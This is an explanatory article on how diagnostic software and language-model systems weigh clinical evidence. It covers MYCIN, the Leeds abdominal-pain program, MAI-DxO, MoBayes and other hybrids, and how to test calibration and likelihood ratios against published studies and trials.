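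Scores fall sharply from the first level to the last, but the levels differ in much more than difficulty. The first is multiple choice and the others are open-ended. An answer could earn the points for matching evidence only if it named a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt had not asked for one. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose those points, which probably explains why every model scored higher on applying evidence than on matching it. Zhao and colleagues also did not test any doctors, so we don't know what a good human score would be. The low score for recommendations is harder to attribute to the test's design, since any useful answer includes a recommendation.

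The benchmark also gives some evidence that models don't apply rules blindly. Its list of dangerous errors includes misusing a threshold, treating a missing test as a valid result, and presenting conditional evidence as a firm diagnosis. The models mostly avoided these errors, with an average score of 0.955 on the real-world scenarios. More often, they failed to use the relevant evidence at all.

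Any such score can become a target. When Zhao and colleagues told two of the models to write longer or shorter answers, the scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. A developer who trained a model to do well on the benchmark could raise its score partly by making its answers longer, much as a hospital could meet the four-hour limit by giving antibiotics to more people.

There is little evidence on the remaining failures. No published tests seem to examine whether models advise against a treatment because its evidence is rated low, or whether they detect that a patient like Boyd's 79-year-old would not have qualified for the trials behind a guideline. No one seems to have checked whether current systems still rely on the DECREASE trials to recommend starting beta-blockers before surgery.

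## Building the steps into software

Developers have been writing diagnostic programs for more than fifty years, and most of these programs follow one of four designs. The designs differ in how much of the reasoning a person can inspect and in where the medical knowledge comes from.

| Design | What it makes explicit | Knowledge it needs | How to audit it | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
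| Rules | The conditions and the resulting action | Decisions that experts made in advance | Read the rule that produced the advice | The author did not foresee the patient |
| Explicit probabilities | Every probability and the arithmetic | The frequency of each finding in each disease | Trace each number to its source and redo the sum | Wrong numbers, overlapping findings, unlisted diseases |
| Language models playing roles | A written discussion | Whatever the model learned in training | Read the discussion, which may not match how the model reached its answer | A convincing argument with poor probabilities behind it |
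| Hybrids | The same as explicit probabilities | The same, plus a model that understands patients | The same, plus a comparison of the patient's words with the recorded findings | The model misrecords an answer, or the calculation fails as above |

### Rules and guidelines written as code

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. It used several hundred if-then rules that specialists had helped to write. One rule classified a bacterium as a streptococcus if it was round, grew in chains and turned purple under the Gram stain.

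Each conclusion has a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The specialists chose these numbers by judgement, and the streptococcus rule has a factor of 0.7. When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their factors like this:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂ × (1 − CF₁)

Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 therefore give 0.82.

Shortliffe wanted to avoid needing the data that a full probability model requires, but in 1986 David Heckerman showed that the formula has a probabilistic meaning. If the factor for a supporting finding equals 1 − 1/LR, then combining two factors is the same as multiplying two likelihood ratios, so MYCIN implicitly assumed conditional independence. For example, factors of 0.7 and 0.4 correspond to likelihood ratios of 3.3 and 1.7, and their product, 5.6, converts back to a factor of 0.82.

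MYCIN did not properly account for pretest probability. A likelihood ratio of 5.6 raises a 20% probability to 58% but a 1% probability to only 5%, yet the certainty factor is 0.82 in both cases.

MYCIN still did well in its own field. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues asked eight specialists to rate treatments for ten patients with meningitis, without telling them who had chosen each treatment. The specialists found MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's faculty. The test covered only ten cases, and doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. A consultation meant sitting at a terminal and typing answers to a long series of questions.

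Hospitals did adopt simpler rules. The Arden Syntax, a standard from around 1990, divides each rule into the event that triggers it, the data it reads, its logic and its action. The earlier rule about a low pretest probability and a negative D-dimer, for example, would run whenever the laboratory reported a D-dimer, and its action would be a message to the doctor. Hospitals store their data differently, so somebody has to rewrite the data-reading part for each one. Developers call this the "curly braces problem", after the brackets that enclose that part of the code. Clinical Quality Language, a newer standard, reduces the problem by basing the logic on a common model of patient data. American regulators use it to define measures of hospital quality.

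The main advantage of a rule is that people can find and remove it. A hospital whose software had a rule to start beta-blockers before surgery could have found and deleted it after the DECREASE scandal. Nobody can do this with a language model that learned the same advice from thousands of documents.

But a program applies its rules literally. A coded Geneva score could add points for the illustrative patient's arthritic knee. If the rules were written separately, the program would also give Boyd's 79-year-old the advice of all five guidelines, without adjusting any of it for the others. Doctors learn to dismiss such messages. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

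### Programs that calculate with probabilities

In Leeds in the early 1970s, F. T. de Dombal and colleagues wrote a program to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. They counted how often each finding occurred in patients with each of seven conditions, including appendicitis and perforated ulcers. For a new patient, the program multiplied each condition's starting probability by the frequencies of the patient's findings, assuming the findings were independent.

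In 1972 they tested it on 304 patients as they arrived at the hospital. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, and the most senior doctor who saw each patient was right in 79.6%. In a companion study, the program did worse with frequencies that clinicians had estimated than with frequencies counted from patients.

A larger study followed in 1986, with 16,737 patients in eight centres. After doctors began using the program, the accuracy of their initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The study compared two periods, so other changes may have contributed. Doctors who used the program also had to fill in a structured form, which could improve a diagnosis even without the computer's calculations.

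The frequencies did not apply as well elsewhere. When doctors in Copenhagen tried the Leeds system on Danish patients, it was less accurate than it had been in Leeds.

INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, was meant to cover all of internal medicine. For each of about 500 diseases, its developers rated how strongly each finding suggested the disease and how often the disease produced the finding. The program added up points based on these ratings. In 1982 Randolph Miller and colleagues tested it on 19 clinicopathological conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine, with 43 confirmed diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 found 25 of them, the hospital's clinicians found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases found 35. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use. Among other faults, it could not reason about the order of events or explain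 its conclusions.

In 1991 Michael Shwe and colleagues rebuilt QMR, the successor to the diagnostic program INTERNIST-1, as a noisy-OR network. They converted its frequency ratings into probabilities and took the starting probability of each disease from hospital discharge statistics. The network ranked diagnoses about as well as QMR's points system had, but each number was now a probability that a statistician could check against data.

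Few doctors used any of these programs. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the need to enter findings in a fixed code, which left clinicians entering data for what critics called a "Greek Oracle". On this view, the reasoning was sound and only the interface failed. That fits the Leeds program fairly well, but INTERNIST-1's developers found flaws in its reasoning.

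The approach has lasted longest where users already code their findings. LIRICAL, published by Peter Robinson and colleagues in 2020, looks for rare genetic diseases. A geneticist enters the patient's abnormalities as standard terms, and the program multiplies the likelihood ratios for each abnormality and, if known, for the patient's genetic variants. It placed the correct disease among its top three in 92.9% of 384 published cases. The results page shows a bar for every finding, so the user can see whether it supports the diagnosis or counts against it.

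The original LIRICAL gives every disease the same pretest probability. With 8,297 diseases in the database, that is about 0.012%, so a patient with four independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would have a 55% probability of the disease. In *Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* (2024), Beckwith, Danis and colleagues added a slider that lets a doctor raise the pretest probability of a whole group of diseases. With the slider at 5, the same four findings give a probability of 88% for a disease in that group.

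The slider significantly improved the ranking of the correct disease in 787 published cases. But Beckwith and colleagues always used it to raise a group that contained the correct disease, so some improvement was almost inevitable. They acknowledge that a mistaken hunch could push the correct disease down the list.

### A panel of language models

A diagnostic agent is a software system that asks questions, orders tests and proposes diagnoses over several steps. The best known is Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which its researchers described in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO simulates a panel of experts who work through a case together.

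The panel has five members, all played by a language model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the preprint that introduced the system in 2025, gives them these jobs:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked differential diagnosis of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and revises it after every new finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that best distinguish the leading diseases.
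- Dr. Challenger argues against the favourite, looks for findings that contradict it, and suggests tests that could refute it.
- Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little and proposes cheaper ones.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the tests exist and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After each discussion, the panel asks the patient something, orders tests, or commits to a diagnosis. Several of the roles target errors from earlier steps. Dr. Challenger, for example, is meant to prevent premature closure. But the model writes the probabilities as text, and no code stores them or checks that a test result has changed them by the amount its likelihood ratio implies.

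Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a test of MAI-DxO on 304 clinicopathological conferences, the same kind of case Miller used for INTERNIST-1. A doctor or program starts with a short summary and must request everything else from a "gatekeeper", another language model that holds the full record. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of these hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

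The earlier announcement, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, reported up to 85%, more than four times the physicians' rate. Those physicians had no reference materials, which may explain part of the difference between the two human scores.

Most of the system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that, according to the study's data, much of the improvement came from better base models, with the panel adding to it, and that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 gave the best results. In the 2025 preprint, OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in about 79% of cases. Adding the panel raised this only to 80% but cut the estimated cost of the tests by about 70%, so the roles seem to have helped mainly with choosing tests.

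The comparison with physicians has several limits. The study included no specialists, as IT之家 points out, although they would usually handle such difficult cases. Every patient in a clinicopathological conference has a confirmed and typically unusual disease, so a system that suspected rare diseases in everybody would not be penalized. The emergency cases are a better test for that tendency. When a published case contains no result for a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

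The benchmark also scores only the final diagnosis and the cost of reaching it, not the probabilities that the panel states along the way.

### MoBayes step by step

In MoBayes, a hybrid system that Kesmen and colleagues built, an explicit Bayesian module keeps the disease probabilities, and a language model only translates between the patient's words and the module's codes.

1. The module starts with a probability for each disease on its list. In the main experiments, these probabilities and the frequency of each finding in each disease came from about a million synthetic patient records, covering 49 diseases and 314 findings.
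2. The language model reads the patient's opening complaint and records each finding as a code, a value and a level of confidence.
3. The module updates every disease's probability by Bayes' rule, treating findings as independent within each disease.
4. It picks the unasked question with the highest expected information gain. This takes about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.
5. The language model phrases the question in everyday words. It knows only whether the module's confidence is low, medium or high, and it never receives the probabilities.
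6. The patient answers. Simple code interprets a plain yes or no, and the language model classifies anything less clear. The module then updates again.
7. After at least 12 questions, the module stops if one disease has reached a chosen threshold, and reports that disease. If no disease has reached it when the questions run out, the module declines to diagnose.

Each recorded answer has one of five confidence labels, which the module converts into a weight c between 0.05 and 1. It then replaces the frequency of the finding in each disease with

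c × frequency + (1 − c)

In the earlier example, one-sided leg swelling occurred in 40% of people with a clot and 10% of people without one, and the patient answered "I think so". MoBayes would normally give this answer a weight of 0.5. This changes the two frequencies to 0.70 and 0.55 and lowers the likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.27. The probability of a clot then rises from 20% to 24%, close to the 27% calculated from how often people give that answer.

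The formula works less well for rare findings. Suppose that 4% of people with a clot cough up blood, compared with 1% of people without one. The ratio is again 4, but a weight of 0.5 shrinks it to 1.03, and even a weight of 0.8 leaves it at only 1.12. A hesitant report of a rare but important symptom therefore has almost no effect. This happens because the formula in effect assumes that 1 − c of the people who lack a finding would give the same answer, which is plausible for a vaguely swollen leg but much less so for coughing up blood.

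### MoBayes against language models on their own

Kesmen and colleagues paired MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, and compared it with six larger models that handled the whole consultation on their own. GPT-5.4-nano also simulated the patients in every test. In the table, a refusal to diagnose counts as an error.

| Test (50 patients each) | MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | Best large model alone |
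|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, first patient simulator | 78% | 60% |
| DDXPlus, second patient simulator | 80% | 60% |
| AgentClinic, cases based on exam questions | 76% | 66% |

MoBayes took its frequencies from DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic records. The test patients were new, but the same process had generated them, so the module had nearly perfect statistics for its patients, which no hospital has. Showing the disease list to a small model working alone did not close the gap.

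Each test used 50 patients, so small differences in score mean little. Three of the paper's experiments appear to use the same setup, which scored 78%, 76% and 70%. On a larger set of 100 AgentClinic cases, MoBayes scored 70%, while one version of MEDDxAgent, a system that leaves the language model in charge, scored 80%.

The results for small models are more convincing. When Kesmen and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4-nano to reason in Bayesian steps on its own, it diagnosed 60% and 41% of patients correctly in two DDXPlus tests of 100 patients each. When MoBayes did the calculation, 82% and 81% were diagnosed correctly. The hybrid cost 1.4 cents per patient, far less than GPT-5.4 (19.6 cents) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (25 cents), though two of the less accurate large models cost only about 1 cent.

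Kesmen and colleagues tested whether the advantage came from better data by having the large model supply the knowledge for both sides. GPT-5.4 listed the findings for 18 diseases and estimated how often each occurs. It also supplied the frequencies the researchers used to generate the patients. They then repeated the test with Gemini 3.1.

| Correct diagnoses | GPT-5.4 family | Gemini 3.1 family |
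|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 72% | 70% |
| Small model alone | 52% | 62% |
| Small model with MoBayes | 70% | 64% |
| Bayesian calculation with every finding supplied correctly | 76% | 74% |

The large models alone were slightly ahead in both families, by one patient and three patients out of 50, although the paper's conclusion describes this as a win for MoBayes. It is still impressive that a small model could match a much larger one at about a tenth of the price per word. But once both sides had the same knowledge, calculating outside the model was no longer more accurate than the large model's own reasoning.

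The test favoured the calculation because the researchers drew each of a patient's findings separately at random, which made the findings independent within each disease, as the module assumes. The approach also depended heavily on which model's estimates it used. When MoBayes used one model's estimates to diagnose the other model's patients, accuracy fell from 70% to 52% in one case and from 64% to 42% in the other, partly because the two models had listed different findings.

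A stopping threshold is useful only if the probabilities are reliable. MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was right 74% of the time when it had to diagnose everyone. With the threshold at 95%, it diagnosed only 58% of patients but was right about 97% of them. A hospital can choose its own balance between accuracy and the share of patients diagnosed by changing the threshold. But for the other five small models, diagnoses with a stated probability of at least 95% were right only 83% to 90% of the time. Each model's figure is based on 25 to 32 patients, but all five suggest overconfidence.

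Kesmen and colleagues also examined 83 wrong diagnoses across the six versions. In 41, the conversational part of the system, which was supposed to handle only language, had produced several findings that the patient did not have. In 16, the disease frequencies could not distinguish between the candidate diagnoses, and in 22 the module erred despite having adequate evidence.

The division of labour also loses information. If the program asks about leg swelling and the patient replies, "No, but I coughed up blood this morning", MoBayes records the "no" and discards the rest. MoBayes can decline to diagnose, but its probabilities must add up to 100% over the listed diseases, so if a patient has an unlisted disease, the nearest match could still pass the threshold.

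### Letting the language model supply the numbers

BALAR and ProbMedTOD divide the work differently. In Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox's *BALAR* (2026), the language model builds a new probability model for each conversation. For a patient with headaches, it might list the possible patterns of onset and triggers, write questions about them, and label each possible answer as likely, neutral or unlikely under each pattern. Fixed code turns the labels into numbers, updates the probabilities and chooses the next question. If the remaining questions can't settle which possibility is correct, the language model adds new ones.

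BALAR can therefore go beyond a closed list, unlike MoBayes. Echarghaoui and colleagues report that it was 30.5% more accurate than the competing methods on a clinical diagnosis test. But it calculates with numbers that nobody has measured. With only three labels, the largest likelihood ratio that a yes-or-no answer can have for any one pattern is the weight of "likely" divided by the weight of "unlikely", so a vague symptom and an almost conclusive one could get the same ratio.

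*ProbMedTOD*, by Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), builds its probability model once, before any consultations. Gemini 3.8 Flash collects symptoms and risk factors from a small set of patient notes, uses medical websites to decide which diseases cause which symptoms, and estimates the probabilities. During a consultation, a second language model receives the probability model's current estimates as advice, but it chooses the questions and makes the final diagnosis.

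The table shows how often the first diagnosis was right for 882 synthetic patients from DDXPlus and for 197 simulated interviews based on real hospital notes about lung diseases.

| Model | DDXPlus, alone → with network | Hospital notes, alone → with network |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37% → 47% | 36% → 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37% → 48% | 38% → 49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% → 53% | 46% → 48% |
| Qwen, 122 billion parameters | 66% → 66% | 58% → 60% |
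| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% → 67% | 63% → 64% |

Small models gained about ten points, and large ones gained almost nothing. Saley and colleagues think the large models already do most of this reasoning implicitly. Another reason is that the network was inaccurate. When it ranked diseases by itself from the patients' recorded findings, it was right for 38% of the DDXPlus patients and 27% of the hospital patients, far below the large models. When Saley and colleagues replaced it with a network built from a million DDXPlus records, the two Qwen3 models in the first rows reached 62% and 63%.

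The network's probabilities were also badly overconfident. Saley and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability of the top diagnosis and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if not). The network scored 0.39 on DDXPlus and 0.44 on the hospital notes, whereas giving every top diagnosis a probability of 50% would have scored 0.25. After they fitted a single correction to other patients from the same sources, the scores improved to 0.22 and 0.18. The correction amounts to raising the probabilities to a power of about 0.20 for DDXPlus and 0.15 for the hospital notes, then rescaling them, much like the power w that shrinks a combined likelihood ratio when findings overlap. The uncorrected probabilities had therefore overstated the strength of the evidence by a factor of five to seven on a logarithmic scale.

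Overlapping findings probably explain part of this, since the network multiplies the probabilities of symptoms as if they were independent within each disease. Missing links are another likely cause. If the network has no link from a disease to a symptom, it gives the symptom a probability of only 1 in 1,000 in people with that disease. When a patient has the symptom, the odds of that disease therefore fall 500-fold relative to a disease that causes the symptom half the time. Correcting the links improved the small models' diagnoses more than correcting the probabilities did.

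### Whether to separate the calculation from the language

An earlier comparison suggested that language models were doing little more than simple calculation. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) took 719 exam questions that asked for the most likely of five diagnoses and had GPT-4o extract five clinical facts from each. They counted how often each fact appeared near each diagnosis in the text on which a language model had trained, then multiplied the frequencies as if the facts were independent. This method got 46.7% of the questions right, compared with 44.1% for OLMo 7B, the model trained on that text. With a different collection of text, it scored 44.5%, compared with 47.0% for the much larger LLaMA 65B.

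Both models were weak by the standards of 2025, and the result doesn't carry over to models that score far higher on such exams. The word counts also measure what people write about, which is a poor guide to how common diseases are. The more useful finding is that the counting method and OLMo chose the same answer on only 38.3% of the questions, and 64.7% of those shared answers were right. An independent calculation can therefore serve as a check even when it is no more accurate than the model.

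The best argument for letting a strong model reason freely is that it works on open-ended cases. MAI-DxO has no fixed list of diseases or findings, and a model that processes the whole conversation will pick up a mention of blood in a patient's answer to a question about legs. OpenAI's o1 had already outdone two physicians on emergency cases, in research since published in *Science*, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The hybrids' results also support this argument, since Saley and colleagues' network barely helped large models, and MoBayes did not beat a large model given the same knowledge.

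Separation can be justified even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A doctor who thinks the patient's pretest probability should be 40% instead of 20% can change that number in an explicit model and see the consequences. She can also lower the stopping threshold for a disease that kills quickly, or replace a likelihood ratio after a better study appears. She can ask a language model to make the same changes, but she can't confirm that it did. An explicit calculation also gives the same answer regardless of the order of the findings, while the models in MedEVM often changed their answers when the order changed.

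Separating the steps makes mistakes easier to find, but somebody still has to look for them. The ProbMedTOD network displayed every number it used, yet its probabilities were overconfident until Saley and colleagues compared them with the correct diagnoses. A precise-looking "97%" from a program that treated overlapping findings as independent could mislead a doctor more than a model's "probably".

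The better design depends mostly on whether researchers have good counts of how often each finding occurs in each disease. When they do and the list of diseases is short, as with de Dombal's seven conditions, an explicit calculation can beat experienced doctors, and a small language model is enough to run the conversation. When a model guesses the frequencies instead, calculating with them mainly helps models too weak to reason well by themselves. For the hardest cases, no suitable table of frequencies exists, and free reasoning by a strong model has the best record.

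The two can also work together. For the illustrative patient, a strong model could take the history freely and draw up the differential diagnosis, while code calculated the probability of a clot from the Geneva score, the D-dimer's published likelihood ratio and the doctor's thresholds. EVD-Harness, which uses ordinary code to check a model's quotations, already divides the work similarly. If the model wanted to send home a patient whose calculated probability was 28%, the doctor would see the conflict and could ask which findings the calculation had left out. She might learn that the model had noticed a relevant finding that the score doesn't cover, or that it had ignored the D-dimer.

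## Testing whether a system weighs evidence properly

A hospital choosing a diagnostic program usually first sees its accuracy, the share of test cases in which it named the right disease. But among 1,000 people like the illustrative patient, 200 have a clot, so a program that never diagnosed a clot would still score 80%. A doctor also can't judge from accuracy whether the program's "3%" is reliable enough to compare with a test threshold of 3.3%. Anyone who can send cases to the program and read its answers can check that reliability without seeing its code.

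### Calibration, worked on ten patients

Suppose three programs each give ten patients a probability of a clot, and four of the ten turn out to have one.

| Patients | Outcome | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clot | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | No clot | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | Clot | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | No clot | 90% | 60% | 40% |

The Brier score averages the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the outcomes (1 for a clot, 0 for no clot), so lower is better. For program A it is

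(1 × 0.9² + 4 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 = 2.50 / 10 = 0.25

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts patients into groups with similar stated probabilities, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of the group. One of the five patients to whom program A gave 10% had a clot (20%), as did three of the five to whom it gave 90% (60%), so

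ECE = 0.5 × |0.10 − 0.20| + 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.60| = 0.20

| | Program A | Program B | Program C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, if above 50% means "clot" | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Programs A and B make the same diagnoses, but A is overconfident, and its Brier score is no better than if it had output 50% every time. C has a perfect ECE but is useless because it gives every patient the same probability. An evaluator should therefore never accept an ECE without a measure of how well the program separates patients who have the disease from those who don't, such as the area under the ROC curve.

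This happens with real models. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Llama3-70B's stated percentages for heart failure had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77. When the researchers added each patient's sex to the prompt, the ECE fell to 0.01, better than that of a classifier trained on the patients' records. But on average, the models' stated percentages ranked patients no better than chance. Llama3-70B had probably begun giving nearly everyone a low figure, close to the 11% who had the disease.

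The ECE also depends on how the patients are grouped. If an evaluator put all ten of program A's patients into one group, the average prediction would be 50% and the observed frequency 40%, so the ECE would halve to 0.10. Ten patients are also far too few to judge calibration. Even if A's 10% predictions were exactly right, at least one of five such patients would have a clot 41% of the time.

Low probabilities take the most data to check, and doctors rely on them when they send patients home. If a program gives 1,000 patients a 3% probability of a clot, an evaluator should expect 30 clots, but chance alone could produce anywhere from about 19 to 41. An average over all patients can hide errors at low probabilities, so the evaluator should check calibration separately near the thresholds doctors will use.

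### Accuracy among the cases it answers

Some programs decline to diagnose when they are unsure, as MoBayes does. Their accuracy then means little without the share of patients they answered.

Suppose one program diagnoses all 100 patients and gets 80 right, while another diagnoses only 60 and gets 57 right, or 95%. A fair comparison would also measure accuracy on the first program's 60 most confident diagnoses. If 58 of those were right, the first program is better at that level of caution. An evaluator should therefore measure each program's accuracy when it diagnoses several different shares of patients, with the confidence cut-off for each share set in advance using other patients.

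She should also follow the patients whom the program declined to diagnose. If a doctor diagnoses half of those 40 correctly, the second program and the doctor together get 77 right, fewer than the first program alone. The declined patients are probably the hardest, so the doctor will probably be less accurate with them than usual. Which patients are declined also matters, because a program that declines nearly everyone with two diseases at once may have an excellent score and be of little use on a ward for elderly patients.

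### Reordering the same evidence

Since the order of the findings shouldn't affect the final probability, an evaluator can shuffle them several times in each of 100 cases and record how far the program's answer moves. She also has to rerun each case unchanged, because many programs give different answers to the same prompt, and only movement beyond that normal variation can be attributed to order. She should compare odds, because a move from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds and crosses the illustrative test threshold, while a move from 50% to 52% barely changes the odds and leaves the decision the same.

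Breathlessness before a fever can suggest something different from breathlessness after it, so an evaluator who shuffles the findings should keep their dates attached. The models in MedEVM often changed their outcomes after such a shuffle, partly because they stopped early.

The same method can test the effect of wording. Yamin and colleagues asked for each probability twice, the second time telling the model that they would score its answer by squared error. The answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the first prompt. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed substantially more.

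A doctor's own guess is harder to judge. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's opinion can push a model towards either kind of recommendation. An experienced doctor's opinion is evidence, so a program may reasonably move towards it. But a doctor who types in "probably pneumonia" and gets "pneumonia" back has learned less than she thinks, and if she then becomes more confident, she is counting her own opinion twice.

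### Changing one finding

The most direct test of how a program weighs evidence is to change a single finding and keep the rest of the case the same. The evaluator describes the illustrative patient without a D-dimer result, then with a positive one, then with a negative one, and asks for the probability of a clot each time. The program might give 20%, 45% and 10%. Dividing the odds after each result by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio the program has in effect used.

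| D-dimer | Correct probability | Program's probability | Correct ratio | Program's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 28% | 45% | 1.58 | 3.27 |
| Negative | 3% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.44 |

This program raises the probability of disease too much after a positive result and lowers it too little after a negative one. After the negative result, the doctor would order a scan that the patient probably doesn't need, because the program's estimate of 10% is well above the test threshold. Both of its likelihood ratios fall outside the confidence intervals from the illustrative study of 1,000 patients (1.48 to 1.69 and 0.07 to 0.23), so uncertainty in the research doesn't explain the error.

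The evaluator should repeat the test from several starting probabilities and with many findings, including irrelevant ones such as the arthritic knee, for which the ratio should be close to 1. She also has to choose cases in which the new finding doesn't overlap with the information already given. If the case already includes a raised result from a similar blood test, a good program will change its probability by less than the published ratio implies, and the evaluator would wrongly mark it down.

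Yamin and colleagues used a related check that needs no published ratio. A program's probability before a result should equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by its estimated probability of each result. If the program above estimates that 67% of such patients will have a positive D-dimer, the average is 0.67 × 45% + 0.33 × 10% = 33%, which contradicts its initial 20%. With the correct figures, the average is 20%.

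Across the four diagnostic tasks, the language models' inconsistencies were typically much larger than those of an ordinary statistical model trained on the true probabilities. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on this measure. No one seems to have published results from testing a current diagnostic system, finding by finding, against measured likelihood ratios, although the test requires few resources.

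### The program as a diagnostic test

A program's output is itself a finding, with a sensitivity, a specificity and likelihood ratios. The faults that distort studies of blood tests, including spectrum effects, can also distort studies of programs.

The best-known example is a sepsis warning model from Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of many American hospitals. The model calculated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it, although there was little independent evidence of its accuracy. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation covering 38,455 hospital stays. The results below are for alerts at a score of 6 or more, which was within Epic's recommended range.

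| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, which give a positive likelihood ratio of 1.9 and a negative ratio of 0.81. An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 7% to 12%, and no alert lowered it to 5%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Epic replied that hospitals needed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair point about the alert threshold, but the ROC area covers every threshold, so choosing a different one would not change it.

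In 2023 Patrick Lyons and colleagues found that the model's accuracy varied widely across nine hospitals in one network, with ROC areas from 0.55 to 0.73. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues at Michigan looked only at the scores the model gave before doctors ordered a blood culture, a sign that they already suspected an infection. The ROC area fell from 0.62 to about 0.5, no better than chance. The model's inputs included things that doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so its alerts partly reflected suspicions the doctors already had.

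Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Local training helps with spectrum effects, but each hospital then has a slightly different model to validate. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an AI-based sepsis test from another company, Prenosis.

The Michigan result suggests that evaluators of any new system should ask what information the program had when it gave its answer, and whether the doctor already had it.

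### From simulated cases to clinicians

Simulated patients are easy to produce, and the evaluator knows the right answer for each. But they reflect the patterns of the process that generated them, which is why MoBayes did so well on patients from the process that had supplied its statistics. Records of real patients are more realistic, but they include only the tests doctors ordered, and a language model may have seen published cases in training. An evaluator can partly avoid both problems by running the program on current patients, without anyone acting on its answers, and comparing those answers with the diagnoses doctors later confirm.

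None of this shows what happens when a doctor reads the output. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Half used GPT-4 along with the usual reference materials, and half used the reference materials alone. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now old, but the trial showed that a program's accuracy alone doesn't predict the accuracy of a doctor who uses it.

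Doctors can also make mistakes by trusting a program that is wrong. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians trained in using AI had access to recommendations from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Those physicians scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both a benefit and misplaced trust. An evaluator should therefore include cases in which the program is wrong and measure how often doctors notice.

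Randomised trials of AI assistance for physicians are small. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) describes one that needed 35 participants per group to detect a 16-percentage-point difference. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point difference would take about 360 per group. A trial with a few dozen doctors that finds no significant effect therefore rules out only large effects.

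### Trials with patients in Kenya

Studies with patients have begun. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested such a system in a primary care clinic. Feasibility studies test whether a system can run safely in a clinic, but a larger comparison is needed to establish whether patients benefit. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the difficulty of choosing what to measure. Researchers can clearly attribute some outcomes to the software, such as the quality of a diagnosis, but these matter less to patients than outcomes such as death, which have many other causes.

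Two studies at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, illustrate both sides of that choice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to review clinicians' entries in patient records and warn of possible errors. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda reported on 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to independent physicians who rated the visits. The clinicians were randomly assigned, according to UCSF's *Editor's Pick*. Patients' reports of their recovery did not differ significantly, and OpenAI, which supplied the model, also helped run the study.

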